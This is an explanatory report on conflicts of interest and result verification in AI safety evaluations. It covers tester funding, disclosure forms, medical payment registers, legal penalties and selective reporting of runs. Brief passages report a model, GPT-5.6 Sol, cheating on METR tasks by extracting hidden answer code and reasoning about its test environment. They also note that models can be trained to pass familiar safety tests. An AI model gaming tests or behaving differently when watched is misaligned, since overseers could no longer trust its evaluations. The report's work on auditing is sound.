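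OpenAI also gives all outside testers free credits for using its models when they need them. It said that neither it nor the testers consider the credits a financial incentive, because testers use them "principally" for the evaluations. This is reasonable for credits spent on the test itself, since testing a model requires running it. Credits that a tester can also spend on its other research are closer to a gift, and the word "principally" does not rule out such use.

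In the published survey, Google DeepMind said that it pays testers for their time, checks their independence beforehand and never makes payment depend on their conclusions. The survey has no answer to the same question from Anthropic or Meta, though both named outside testers elsewhere in it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both make the final decision on what their own reports include about outside testing.

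The institute concluded that almost no company obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+ for assessing risk, the highest grade any company got in that category. OpenAI disclosed that many of its own teams had begun using the model before its outside testers finished, so the testers' results came too late to affect the decision to allow that use.

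The institute has interests of its own. Its mission is to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and it grades companies partly on whether they answered its survey and endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence. It acknowledges that it cannot verify individual company claims and must assume official reports are truthful, so the accuracy of its findings about testers' ties depends on what the companies told it.

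### FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, developed FrontierMath, a benchmark of expert-level mathematics problems. On 20 December 2024 it revealed that OpenAI had supported the work, according to Feedbagel's *Epoch AI criticized for delayed disclosure of OpenAI funding for FrontierMath benchmark*, a summary of a press report. OpenAI used FrontierMath to demonstrate o3, its forthcoming flagship model, and most people learned about the funding only after OpenAI announced the results. Some AI researchers and commentators accused Epoch of impropriety.

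People who admired o3's score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical skill, didn't know that OpenAI had helped pay for the test. The same thing could happen with a safety benchmark. The late disclosure was a failure of openness, but it did not show that the score was wrong. Prompt disclosure of the funding would not have been enough to judge the score, because people would also have needed to know whether OpenAI had seen the problems and whether it had trained the model on them.

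In *Our funding*, Epoch AI now commits to disclosing "any research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry". It lists OpenAI's part in developing FrontierMath and two further projects with the company in 2026: an audit of the benchmark's data and a tool for verifying answers to a related set of unsolved problems. It also lists model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI, and a small pilot for Anthropic. When choosing partners, Epoch considers whether it will keep full editorial independence over anything it publishes.

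This is a better declaration than most developers make about their testers, but it omits the dollar amounts readers would most want, those of Epoch's company contracts. Epoch does give amounts for nearly all the large donations it has received. These add up to about $50 million, of which about $48 million came from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Readers can see that Epoch relies heavily on one donor, but not whether OpenAI's contracts were worth $30,000 or several million.

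Epoch also discloses that it invests part of its money in AI and semiconductor shares. It explains that any gains would give it more money in scenarios where its work matters most. The investments may be sensible, but they give an organisation that measures AI progress a stake in how investors value that progress. Declarations are most useful for revealing interests like this, which few readers would have guessed.

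### Results that hurt the developer

Developers have published findings that seem to go against their interests. In the Opus 5.5 system card, Anthropic reported that the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model it tested as a coding agent. It ran these tests without some of the safeguards that customers' versions have. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". In September 2026, OpenAI rated a model, GPT-6 Astra, at its critical level for cybersecurity for the first time, and it later scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

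These admissions are stronger evidence the more a developer loses by making them. Anthropic lost little by moving from "very low" to "low", since it released the models anyway. The change had also become hard to avoid, because it followed disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's critical rating also helped to advertise Astra. Scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra is much stronger evidence, because OpenAI gave up a launch.

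That decision shows that OpenAI's internal tests can find a serious problem and that its managers will sometimes act on one at considerable expense. It is evidence against the claim that internal evaluations are only for show. OpenAI may have had other reasons for caution, such as fear of another public incident, but it still withdrew the model.

It doesn't show how many problems the tests miss, or how OpenAI treats results just on the acceptable side of a threshold. In the previous section's example, someone who collected only the interested tester's unfavorable reports would have 80 true cases of it acting against its own interest, and no sign of the 120 dangerous models it had passed.

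## What a checkable declaration would contain

Researchers have drafted much of the form a developer would need. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) draws on 25 earlier papers and interviews with experts to determine what a report on an AI evaluation should contain. Its "audit card" has six parts: who the evaluators were, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, the integrity of the process, and how others reviewed the result. A developer can publish the card separately or include it in a system card.

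Most questions about conflicts of interest come under integrity. Evaluators state how the developer chose them, what relationships and financial interests they have, and whether the developer has paid them before. They also describe how they are paid, whether any of that pay depends on performance, and what their contract forbids them to reveal.

### What existing reports leave out

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 on each part of the card, giving 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a full account. The reports averaged 1.25 for what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for how they tested it, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for integrity. No report scored 2 for integrity, and only three scored 1. Those three mostly described arrangements with people hired to provide a human comparison, rather than with the team running the evaluation.

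Outside evaluators did no better than developers on integrity. The reports by METR and AISI all scored 0, as did the cards for OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3. These scores measure only how much a report discloses, so a report can get full marks for review if its authors say that nobody reviewed it and explain why.

One person at a developer told the researchers that reports omit such details for lack of time, or because their writers think the technical description is enough. Of the 21 laws, guidelines and company policies the researchers examined, only 8 called for reporting on integrity and only 2 on access. A March 2025 draft of the European Union's code of practice required developers to check outside evaluators for conflicts of interest, but not to include the findings in the report they send to regulators.

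Government testing institutes now support at least the principle of disclosure. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the AAIMES Network, an international group of these institutes, lists potential conflicts of interest among the minimum that every evaluator should disclose. It leaves the wording to the evaluator, so a vague statement such as "we work closely with the developer" might pass.

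### The form, filled in for an invented model

Audit cards suit any evaluator, but a developer testing its own model needs extra fields because the company has a stake in the results, as well as the people doing the work. Suppose a developer called Northmoor tests whether its new model, Heron 2, can break into computer networks. Heron 2 solves 17 of 50 tasks, and Northmoor declares its interests on the form below. Fields marked "added" have no real counterpart in *Audit Cards*, and those marked "extended" expand on its questions.

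| Field | Northmoor's entry | Record that could confirm it | Who could inspect the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (extended) | One employee designed the test, two ran it and three checked the grading. The head of research approved the result. | Work assignments, grading log, signed approval | An auditor bound to confidentiality |
| Shares and bonuses (extended) | Six of the seven own shares, four of them worth over $1 million. The head of research gets $300,000 if Heron 2 launches by 30 June. | Share register, records of share grants, bonus contracts | The same auditor, who publishes only totals |
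| What each result would trigger (added) | 0–19 tasks solved: launch on 12 June. 20–34: six-week delay to add safeguards. 35 or more: no launch. | Decision plan, dated and signed before the test | Anyone, once the results are out |
| Dealings with outside evaluators (extended) | Quillon, a security firm, received $400,000 and $150,000 in model credits for a separate test. It also has a $2 million contract to protect Northmoor's servers. | Contracts, and the payment ledgers of both companies | The auditor |
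| Ownership of tests and graders (added) | Northmoor wrote the tasks. Its older model Heron 1 graded 2,500 attempts, and staff checked 200 of them. | Version history of the tasks, grading log | A government testing institute |
| Editing (added) | Legal and communications staff could change the text. Quillon could correct errors about its own test but could not block changes. | Saved drafts of the report | The auditor |
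| Withheld (extended) | The tasks, Quillon's methods for getting round safeguards, and one earlier run with different tools. | Unredacted report, list of all runs | A government testing institute |

The entry on triggers is probably the most informative. Heron 2 would have triggered a six-week delay by solving three more tasks, so anyone with access to the transcripts should start with the tasks it nearly solved. A score of 5 would have warranted less suspicion, even with the same people and bonuses.

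Northmoor has to write this entry before the test, because once it has the score it can set the threshold wherever it likes. To show that it did, it could deposit the plan with a government institute or publish a hash of the plan, which is a short code computed from the file. The code changes if anyone alters the file, so when Northmoor later publishes the plan, readers can recompute the code and check that the plan is the same.

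Some developers will object that they can't reduce a launch decision to a number. The honest entry is then "the head of research decides after seeing the result", so that readers know the person deciding stands to earn $300,000 from a June launch.

### Confirming private facts without publishing them

Northmoor's graders may reasonably want to keep their names and wealth private. Staufer and colleagues suggest that evaluators could report personal background in anonymous, aggregated form, and shareholdings can be reported the same way. The auditor would receive the seven names, look them up in Northmoor's records and publish one sentence confirming that six own shares.

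The auditor would need more than the official share register, because employees often hold shares through a broker, whose name appears there instead of theirs. Northmoor's records of the shares it has granted would identify most of these holdings but wouldn't show whether employees had since sold them. Neither source would show that a grader's husband had invested in the company, so the auditor would have to rely on a signed statement from the grader.

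Aggregating disclosures by group doesn't protect privacy when a group has only one member. Northmoor has one head of research, so everyone will know whose bonus depends on the launch. That loss of privacy seems fair because the head of research has the power to approve the result.

A company could conceal an evaluation run more easily than a payment. If Northmoor leaves a payment to Quillon off the form, Quillon's accounts should still show it, so both companies would have to agree to hide it. But only Northmoor keeps the drafts of its report and the list of its runs. An auditor can check that those records agree with one another, and with the computing bills if Northmoor rents its computers.

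The last field is also the easiest to abuse, because a developer has good reasons to keep some things secret. In the AAIMES Network's scheme, the public receives enough to understand an evaluation, trusted bodies such as governments may see sensitive material under controls, and the developer gets the full details of any weakness. For Heron 2, Northmoor would keep the hacking tasks out of the published report but let a government institute read them. Northmoor couldn't use the scheme to justify hiding the earlier run from the public, since the number of tasks solved in that run wouldn't help an attacker. It should therefore give a separate reason for each thing it withholds.

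### A declaration from September 2026

Few evaluators have published anything this detailed, but *IB²* (Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan, 2026) comes close on several fields. It isn't a safety evaluation; it ranks eleven AI systems on office work such as reading spreadsheets and querying databases. All three researchers work for Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems to businesses and competes with several of the companies whose products they ranked, so they had an obvious stake in the results.

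They disclosed their employer, its business and its funding of the study. Iterate.ai paid the full $245.99 cost of running the models, and no vendor supplied credits, discounts or early access. They also disclosed that they hadn't notified the vendors or given them a chance to reply before publication.

No Iterate.ai product appears in the ranking, but Stenstrom and colleagues do not accept this as proof of fairness. They had developed the tasks while working with Iterate.ai's own systems, so the tasks might suit those systems and the habits of the people who built them. They concluded that the conflict "cannot be mitigated by design".

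They were just as frank about withholding the tasks and answers. Outsiders can't disprove the results without this material, and the authors do not claim that their safeguards fully answer this objection. They also withheld the name of one company that ran a model for them, because its terms of service prohibit benchmarking. Under their own rules, this leaves one row of the ranking incompletely identified.

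The declaration does not fully cover the seven fields. In the paragraph on commercial interest, the authors name their employer but do not disclose whether they own shares in it. They identify the person accountable for the answer key only as the "IB² Benchmark Maintainer", and they plan to have two independent people review the answers before a later version. They built the test to help decide when Iterate.ai's products were ready for release, but published no results for those products.

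Some claims in the declaration are also easier to check than others. An auditor could confirm the $245.99 from invoices in an afternoon. The claim that nobody changed an answer after seeing a vendor's response is harder to confirm. The published plan for each run includes a hash of the test's contents, which would reveal a later change. But the hash can't show whether the original answers were fair, and the people who wrote them had an interest in the outcome.

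### Comparing doctors' declarations with the payers' records

Medical researchers have compared doctors' declarations of interest with an independent record. US law requires makers of drugs and medical devices to report the payments they make to doctors, and the government publishes these reports in a register called Open Payments. The register covers every transfer worth more than $10, according to *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it*. It is independent of the declarations because the companies, not the doctors, supply the information.

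*A cross-sectional examination of conflict-of-interest disclosures of physician-authors* (Baraldi, Picozzo and colleagues, 2022) covered 118 doctors who had published clinical trials in the New England Journal of Medicine or JAMA in 2017. Companies had paid 106 of them, and 86 of those (81%) had failed to disclose some or all of the money. The 23 who were paid the most had received $6.32 million in total and hadn't disclosed $3 million of it.

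The 81% includes doctors who forgot to report a small payment, such as a lunch, as well as doctors who hid large ones. In an interview, *High Rates of Financial Conflict-of-Interest Non-Disclosure in High-Impact US Medical Journals*, the researchers said that 20 of the 106 doctors had disclosed everything, 33 had disclosed nothing, and about half had disclosed at least half of what they received.

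Chhabra, Madan and Tichansky (2026), in *Potential conflict of interest of SAGES annual meeting presentations*, also found large omissions when they checked 683 US doctors whose research was presented at a surgical society's 2023 and 2024 meetings. Companies had paid 165 of them more than $10,000 each over the two years before the meeting, and about half of the 165 had declared nothing. Nearly half of those who did declare had left out at least one company.

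Chhabra and colleagues report that 88% of authors disclosed appropriately, but that figure includes everyone who had no large payment to declare. An AI developer could produce an equally reassuring number by including every employee, whether or not they had a stake. The more useful figure for readers is the share of people with a stake who declared it.

Omission rates in other studies vary widely, largely because researchers count different things. *Contemporary Analysis of Inconsistencies Between Physician-reported Disclosures at the AAOS Annual Meeting* (Bovonratwet, Islam and colleagues, 2022) found that about 35% of the 1,380 orthopaedic researchers checked had made declarations that didn't match the register. *Financial Disclosures Reported by Industry Among Authors* (Nguyen, Joly-Chevrier and colleagues, 2023) found that 54% of 149 eye-care guideline authors who had declared no financial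 interests had received payments.

Smaller and less relevant payments account for part of this. In *Extent, transparency and impact of industry funding for pelvic mesh research*, 40% of 247 doctors declared no conflict despite receiving payments, but many of the undeclared sums were between $100 and $1,000. *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Propensity Score-Matched Studies Evaluating Biologics and Biosimilars* counted only payments relevant to the research. Of 116 authors with such payments, 77% disclosed them all and 13% disclosed none.

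Doctors have to decide which of their payments are relevant, and they may decide in their own favor. Chhabra and colleagues want medical societies to stop speakers from declaring that they have no "relevant" interests, and to let the audience judge relevance. They also want speakers to give amounts, which Wikipedia lets paid editors leave out. The seven-field form follows both suggestions, with broad ranges for shares and exact sums for contracts.

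The register has errors of its own. Madan, who wrote the surgical study with two others, found payments listed under his name that probably belong to another doctor with the same name, and nobody has corrected them. The researchers also had to exclude more than half of the speakers and co-authors, including trainees and foreign doctors, whom the register doesn't cover. They found the work so laborious that they don't recommend it to medical societies, and would prefer software that fills in each speaker's declaration from the register.

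The people who receive declarations may have stakes too. *Industry payments to physician journal editors* (Wong, Avalos and Callaham, 2019) found that 212 of 333 senior editors at 35 medical journals had received payments from industry. This is a reason to have someone other than the people who receive declarations check them, though it doesn't show that the editors were lenient with anyone.

No US federal law requires AI developers to report what they pay outside evaluators. A voluntary register would help only a little, judging by the United Kingdom, where doctors can refuse to be named as recipients of payments. By one estimate, only 55% of payments there are linked to an individual doctor. People with more to hide would presumably be more likely to refuse.

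Doctors left out payments that anyone could look up online. Many probably forgot, or thought the payments irrelevant. But they also had little reason to expect trouble, like the influencers whom European regulators checked.

### Penalties for a false declaration

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, is the law closest to the subject. Since January 2026 it has prohibited frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. The act defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also tell the truth about whether they are following their published safety framework.

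The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. A statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances isn't a violation.

The law may not cover every false entry on Northmoor's form. A lie about the threshold for launching Heron 2 is plainly a statement about managing risk, if the risk is large enough, but a lie about who owns shares might not be. Northmoor could remove the doubt by promising in its safety framework to complete the form accurately. A false declaration would then also breach the framework, and the law penalises such breaches separately.

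SB 53 already helps with the field on withheld material. Developers may redact the documents the law requires them to publish, for example to protect trade secrets or public safety, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can. They must also keep the unredacted version for five years, so the record an inspector would need should still exist.

Consumer-protection law is broader but less certain to apply. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce, which could include a false declaration that customers relied on when choosing a model. The FTC generally can't obtain a civil penalty for a first deception of this kind. It gets an order instead, and a company that later breaks the order can owe more than $50,000 per violation.

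California's own laws on unfair competition and false advertising allow penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, starting with the first, and courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per communication. If a court treated a false declaration sent to 100,000 customers as 100,000 violations, the maximum penalty would be $250 million. The attorney general would first have to persuade the court that the declaration was part of selling the product.

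To protect investors, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5 prohibits untrue statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling shares. It applies to private companies raising money as well as listed ones. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. An evaluation result that decides whether a flagship model can launch would often be material, but one grader's shareholding probably wouldn't be. For wilful violations, a company can be fined up to $25 million, and an individual can be fined up to $5 million and imprisoned for up to 20 years.

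In Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a company doesn't violate SEC Rule 10b-5(b)'s ban on misleading statements by silence alone. The omission has to make something the company said misleading. This is a good reason to use a form with fixed fields, because a developer that writes "none" beside "other business with outside evaluators" has made a statement that a court can test, which it could avoid by publishing no declaration.

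### When a penalty is large enough

A penalty deters a company that weighs costs against benefits only if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from the false statement.

Suppose Northmoor is about the size of Anthropic. According to a source cited by Reuters, Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year by the end of July 2026. That is about $1.25 billion a week. If a new model affects a tenth of revenue, a one-week delay puts about $125 million of sales at stake.

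The maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million. Even if Northmoor were certain to be caught, it would pay at most $1 million to protect $125 million. If it had a one-in-five chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $625 million to deter it. If seven false fields counted as seven violations, the maximum would still be only $7 million.

The $125 million overstates the gain, because most customers would still buy after a week's delay. If nine-tenths of the delayed sales were eventually made, Northmoor would lose $12.5 million. Some of that would have been spent running the model, so the lost profit would be smaller. But if a company had $12.5 million to gain and a one-in-five chance of being caught, the fine would have to be at least $62.5 million to deter it. At those odds, a $1 million fine deters only lies worth less than $200,000.

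European law comes closer. The EU's AI Act lets regulators fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover for answering their requests with misleading information. For a company with a turnover of $65 billion, the maximum fine is $1.95 billion. A one-in-five chance of paying that has an expected cost of $390 million, more than the whole $125 million. But the rule wouldn't cover a false entry in a published system card unless regulators also asked about it, and regulators rarely impose the maximum.

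Besides paying fines, a company may lose customers and face lawsuits from investors or people harmed by the model. If a company were worth $1.1 trillion, the low end of the range investors considered for Anthropic, and the exposure of a lie cut its value by 1%, shareholders would lose $11 billion. Even a 1% chance of exposure would cost them $110 million on average, far more than $12.5 million.

This makes the deterrent look stronger than the fine alone would suggest, but its strength depends on what the company lied about. Investors might well punish a company for concealing a failed test, but they would be unlikely to take $11 billion off its value for forgetting to mention a consulting contract with Quillon. The medical studies found that such omissions are common, and they are probably the ones that the risk of a fall in market value discourages least.

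The calculation is also different for the person signing the form. Northmoor's head of research gains $300,000 if Heron 2 launches on time, while a fine under SB 53 falls on the company. Northmoor could make her repay the bonus if it catches her in a false declaration, but with a one-in-five chance of being caught, she would still keep $240,000 on average. To deter her, the company would have to threaten something worth more than $1.5 million, such as the loss of her job and her unvested shares, or check so often that she could expect to be caught. It would be simpler not to tie her bonus to the launch date.

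## How reported results can be checked

Northmoor could fill in every field of its form truthfully and still publish a misleading score for Heron 2. A different test, better tools for the model or another way of counting might have raised the score from 17 tasks to 20, the number that delays the launch.

Northmoor could make the model look safe without anyone lying. The team could pick tasks the model is bad at, give the model few attempts, mark a half-finished break-in as a failure, stop testing once the score looks acceptable, or publish only one of several runs.

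### The test and the model's tools

In 2025 OpenAI tested its o3 model on troubleshooting virology experiments, a skill that could help someone make a biological weapon. On a version of the test in which the model picks a single answer, o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the test, later ran both models on the version it recommends, in which they have to find every correct answer. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025). The easier version had not shown this improvement. SecureBio published its recommendation only after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI's choice of version is not evidence that it was trying to hide anything.

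Results also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model can remember between steps. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's best scores with two harnesses on a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write down, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. At the maximum reasoning setting, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%.

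Both scores are legitimate. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models on equal terms, and the adapter to see what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. It now publishes both scores and labels them. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. The fair comparison uses the Standard harness for both models, and the gain from 7.8% to 62.7% is still very large.

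These scores show where a developer's effort is likely to go, although they measure skill at puzzles and don't show that anyone was biased. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how staff investigated Sol's poor results on the games and found that the harness was discarding the model's reasoning after every move. They changed two settings to match those in OpenAI's own products, and Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. A developer has good reason to investigate a low score that makes its model look weak, but much less reason to check the harness for faults when a low score makes the model look safe.

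Outsiders can't assume that somebody else will find a capability that testers missed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that current tests cannot yet rule out a harmful capability, and that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on what a model could do.

Comparing a developer's reports over time can mislead readers, because an apparent improvement in safety may come from a change in the test. In its August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI warned that readers should generally not compare the new scores directly with those in earlier system cards, because its graders, datasets and other details change.

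### Three scores from one set of runs

METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR then had to decide how to count the cheating.

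| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

METR published all three figures and considered none of them robust. If it had published only the first, which followed its usual method, readers would not have known how much the result depended on the rule.

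No rule for scoring cheating is obviously right in a safety evaluation, because a model that steals the answer shows some skill at getting round restrictions without showing that it can write the software. METR still concluded that Sol fell short of OpenAI's critical level for AI self-improvement. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

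### Reporting the best of several runs

Suppose a test detects a model's dangerous ability 70% of the time. A developer that plans a single run and reports it will report "not detected" 30% of the time. If the developer instead runs five independent versions of the test and reports only the most favourable result, it will report "not detected" about 83% of the time, because the chance that all five detect the ability is 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

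The chance is also 83% if the developer does up to five runs and stops at the first "not detected". This may feel more innocent to the team, because they can tell themselves that each earlier version had a fault they needed to fix.

Suppose readers initially give the model a 20% chance of having the ability, and the test never raises a false alarm. If a single planned run does not detect the ability, readers should lower their estimate to 7%. If the developer runs the test five times and reports only the most favorable result, they should lower it only to 17%, but readers who don't know about the other four runs will lower it to 7%. If all five runs had failed to detect the ability and the developer had reported every one, the estimate should have fallen below 0.1%. Running more tests is useful, but concealing some of the results misleads readers.

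Versions of a test usually share some prompts, tools or tasks, so they tend to succeed or fail together. The true chance of a misleading report would then be between 30% and 83%.

A similar practice became common on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking visitors which of two anonymous answers they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let some companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

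To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so chance could easily explain the gap. With that margin, the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. The researchers also submitted two slightly different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

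The best score among Meta's 27 versions contains some luck, even though the versions presumably differed and picking the best of several models is ordinary product development. People who don't know about the other 26 can't allow for that luck. Singh and colleagues add that nobody guaranteed that customers could use the version on the leaderboard. Several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and they disclosed this. Their stake is a reason to check their criticism of the site's policies, but it doesn't affect the statistical point about picking the best score.

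### What a developer can publish

The weakest check is a test plan whose date outsiders can verify. Northmoor would write down the model version, the tasks, the harness, the number of runs, the scoring rule and when it will stop testing. Readers could then compare the plan with the report and ask about any differences. *Reproducibility* (2025) explains that this practice, known as preregistration, lets reviewers separate predictions from explanations that researchers thought of after seeing the data. Researchers in other fields generally recommend it, although it can make projects longer and more stressful. AI research venues didn't require it when the paper appeared.

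A developer can defeat this check by secretly running the test first and then filing a plan that it knows will give a good result. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) prevented this by fixing its plan before the models it would test existed. The paper studied how researchers can try different models and settings until they get the finding they want. It fixed its data, 11 configurations and rules for excluding answers on 25 March 2026, then applied the plan to six models released later. A developer could do something similar by filing its safety test plan before it finishes training the model.

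A test plan can allow for changes without letting the developer hide them. Testers may not be able to plan everything, because they often have to adjust their prompts to find out what a model can do. *Best Practice*, guidance from a group of government institutes called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (AAIMES Network), allows such changes but asks evaluators to record each one, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

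A full list of runs is a stronger check, because it shows whether the published result is typical. Northmoor would list every attempt, including those it abandoned, with the date, settings and score. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) suggests that reviewers ask how many configurations the researchers tested. In the illustrative case, the answer would be five, which would prompt readers to ask for the other four results.

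But only Northmoor keeps that list, so it could leave runs off. Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish every score permanently and forbid companies from withdrawing any. This could work on a leaderboard because the site has its own record of each submission.

Northmoor could also release its logs, which contain the prompts, the model's actions and the grader's decisions. An outsider can use them to rescore a run without access to the model. For example, someone who disagreed with METR's standard rule on cheating could apply a different one. Outsiders could also check for signs that the model misunderstood a task or ran out of time. But logs record only what the model did in those runs. If the testers gave it poor tools, outsiders can't tell from the logs what it could have done with better ones. Logs of hacking or weapons tests may also contain instructions too dangerous to publish.

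### What developers have published so far

STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, covers much of this information. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out the standard's 28 criteria after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The criteria include reporting the number of runs, the safeguards active during the test, and whether the evaluators chose their score thresholds before or after testing. A report on a bad test can still meet all the criteria, because they cover only how well the report explains what the evaluators did.

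Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who all helped write STREAM, applied it to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they counted, 16 were met at least partly by one or more reports, including eight that were met fully. No report met the other seven. The detail also varied within a single report. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test and 8 of the 22 that applied to another.

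None of the reports gave a sample question, a full account of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. Without the last two, readers can hardly tell whether a reassuring score means that the model lacks the ability or that the testers didn't try hard enough to draw it out.

The Gemini report also left out human scores. Reed and colleagues added them and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had beaten human experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, though on one test the experts had answered a harder version. Google DeepMind had compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not that it had reached expert level.

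The three reports date from spring 2025, before STREAM existed, and were among the most detailed available. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a newer study of AI testing in general, collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, the published record lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test. Where developers and outsiders had both reported on the same thing, outsiders gave 16.6% of these settings and developers gave none.

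For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a test, only one party had reported results, so readers had nothing to compare them with. When several organisations had reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Differences in settings could explain many of these gaps, but readers can't tell because the settings are missing. The collection covers tests of every kind, so the figures may not hold for safety evaluations.

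### What an outsider can check

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, divides outside assessments into three types by purpose. In confirmation, the outsider checks whether the developer ran its own evaluation properly and drew sound conclusions. In robustness work, the outsider tests those conclusions using different methods. In supplementation, the outsider provides expertise or staff for the developer's internal testing.

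Supplementation can make an evaluation much better, but it isn't a check on the developer, because the outsider helps produce the result. A developer that mentions a respected biosecurity group in its system card should therefore explain what the group did. If the group wrote questions for the developer's own test, readers still have to trust the developer's report of the score.

Outsiders can check robustness with tests that they keep hidden from the developer. They need unpublished tasks and access to the model, and they get a score that the developer could not have prepared for. Preparation can make a large difference. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test resembling the site rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. A developer could similarly train a model to behave well in familiar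 safety tests without making it much safer elsewhere.

Secret tests are hard to keep secret. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer receives the tasks as soon as the outsider uses them. The public also can't judge questions it has never seen, so flaws in a secret test may go unnoticed for longer than they would in a public one.

In a re-run, an outsider repeats the developer's test. This requires almost the same version of the model, the exact prompts, the harness and the scoring instructions. The forum reports that re-runs often uncover mistakes in the original software or show that small changes in wording affect the score. It acknowledges that re-runs are expensive, that developers may refuse to share commercial secrets, and that models don't always give the same answer.

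When a model's score is close to a threshold, chance can determine which side it falls on. If Heron 2 had an independent 34% chance of solving each of the 50 tasks, it would average 17, but more than one in five honest re-runs would reach 20 and trigger the delay. Real tasks differ in difficulty, which would make repeated scores agree somewhat more closely. Even so, Northmoor and the outsider should decide in advance how many times to repeat the test and how to combine the scores, so that neither can stop as soon as it gets a result it likes.

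Re-running a badly designed test will only reproduce the bad result, so the forum also describes a methodology review, in which experts ask, for instance, whether a hacking exercise measures real offensive skill or just an ability to solve puzzles. In a holistic review, they examine the reasoning from the results to the conclusion that the model is safe. Reviewers who only read documents won't catch errors in the software, so these reviews work best alongside a re-run.

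Repeating an evaluation will not help if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol did substantial reasoning about METR's test environment.

The forum's members are the companies whose work outsiders would check, and its report recommends outside assessment only "in appropriate contexts". The report notes that assessors usually re-run results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. This is a sensible use of a small budget, but a developer can guess which results assessors will re-run and take more care with those.

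A random backcheck removes that advantage. The developer publishes all its results first, and an outsider then picks some at random and repeats them. Suppose Northmoor publishes 40 results and has distorted one of them. If the outsider repeats eight, the chance of picking the distorted one is 20%, the same chance of detection that made a $1 million fine a weak deterrent. If Northmoor has distorted four, the chance of picking at least one is 43% when the outsider repeats five results and 70% when the outsider repeats ten. Economists have tried backchecks on pollution auditors in India, in a randomised trial that also changed how the auditors were chosen and paid.

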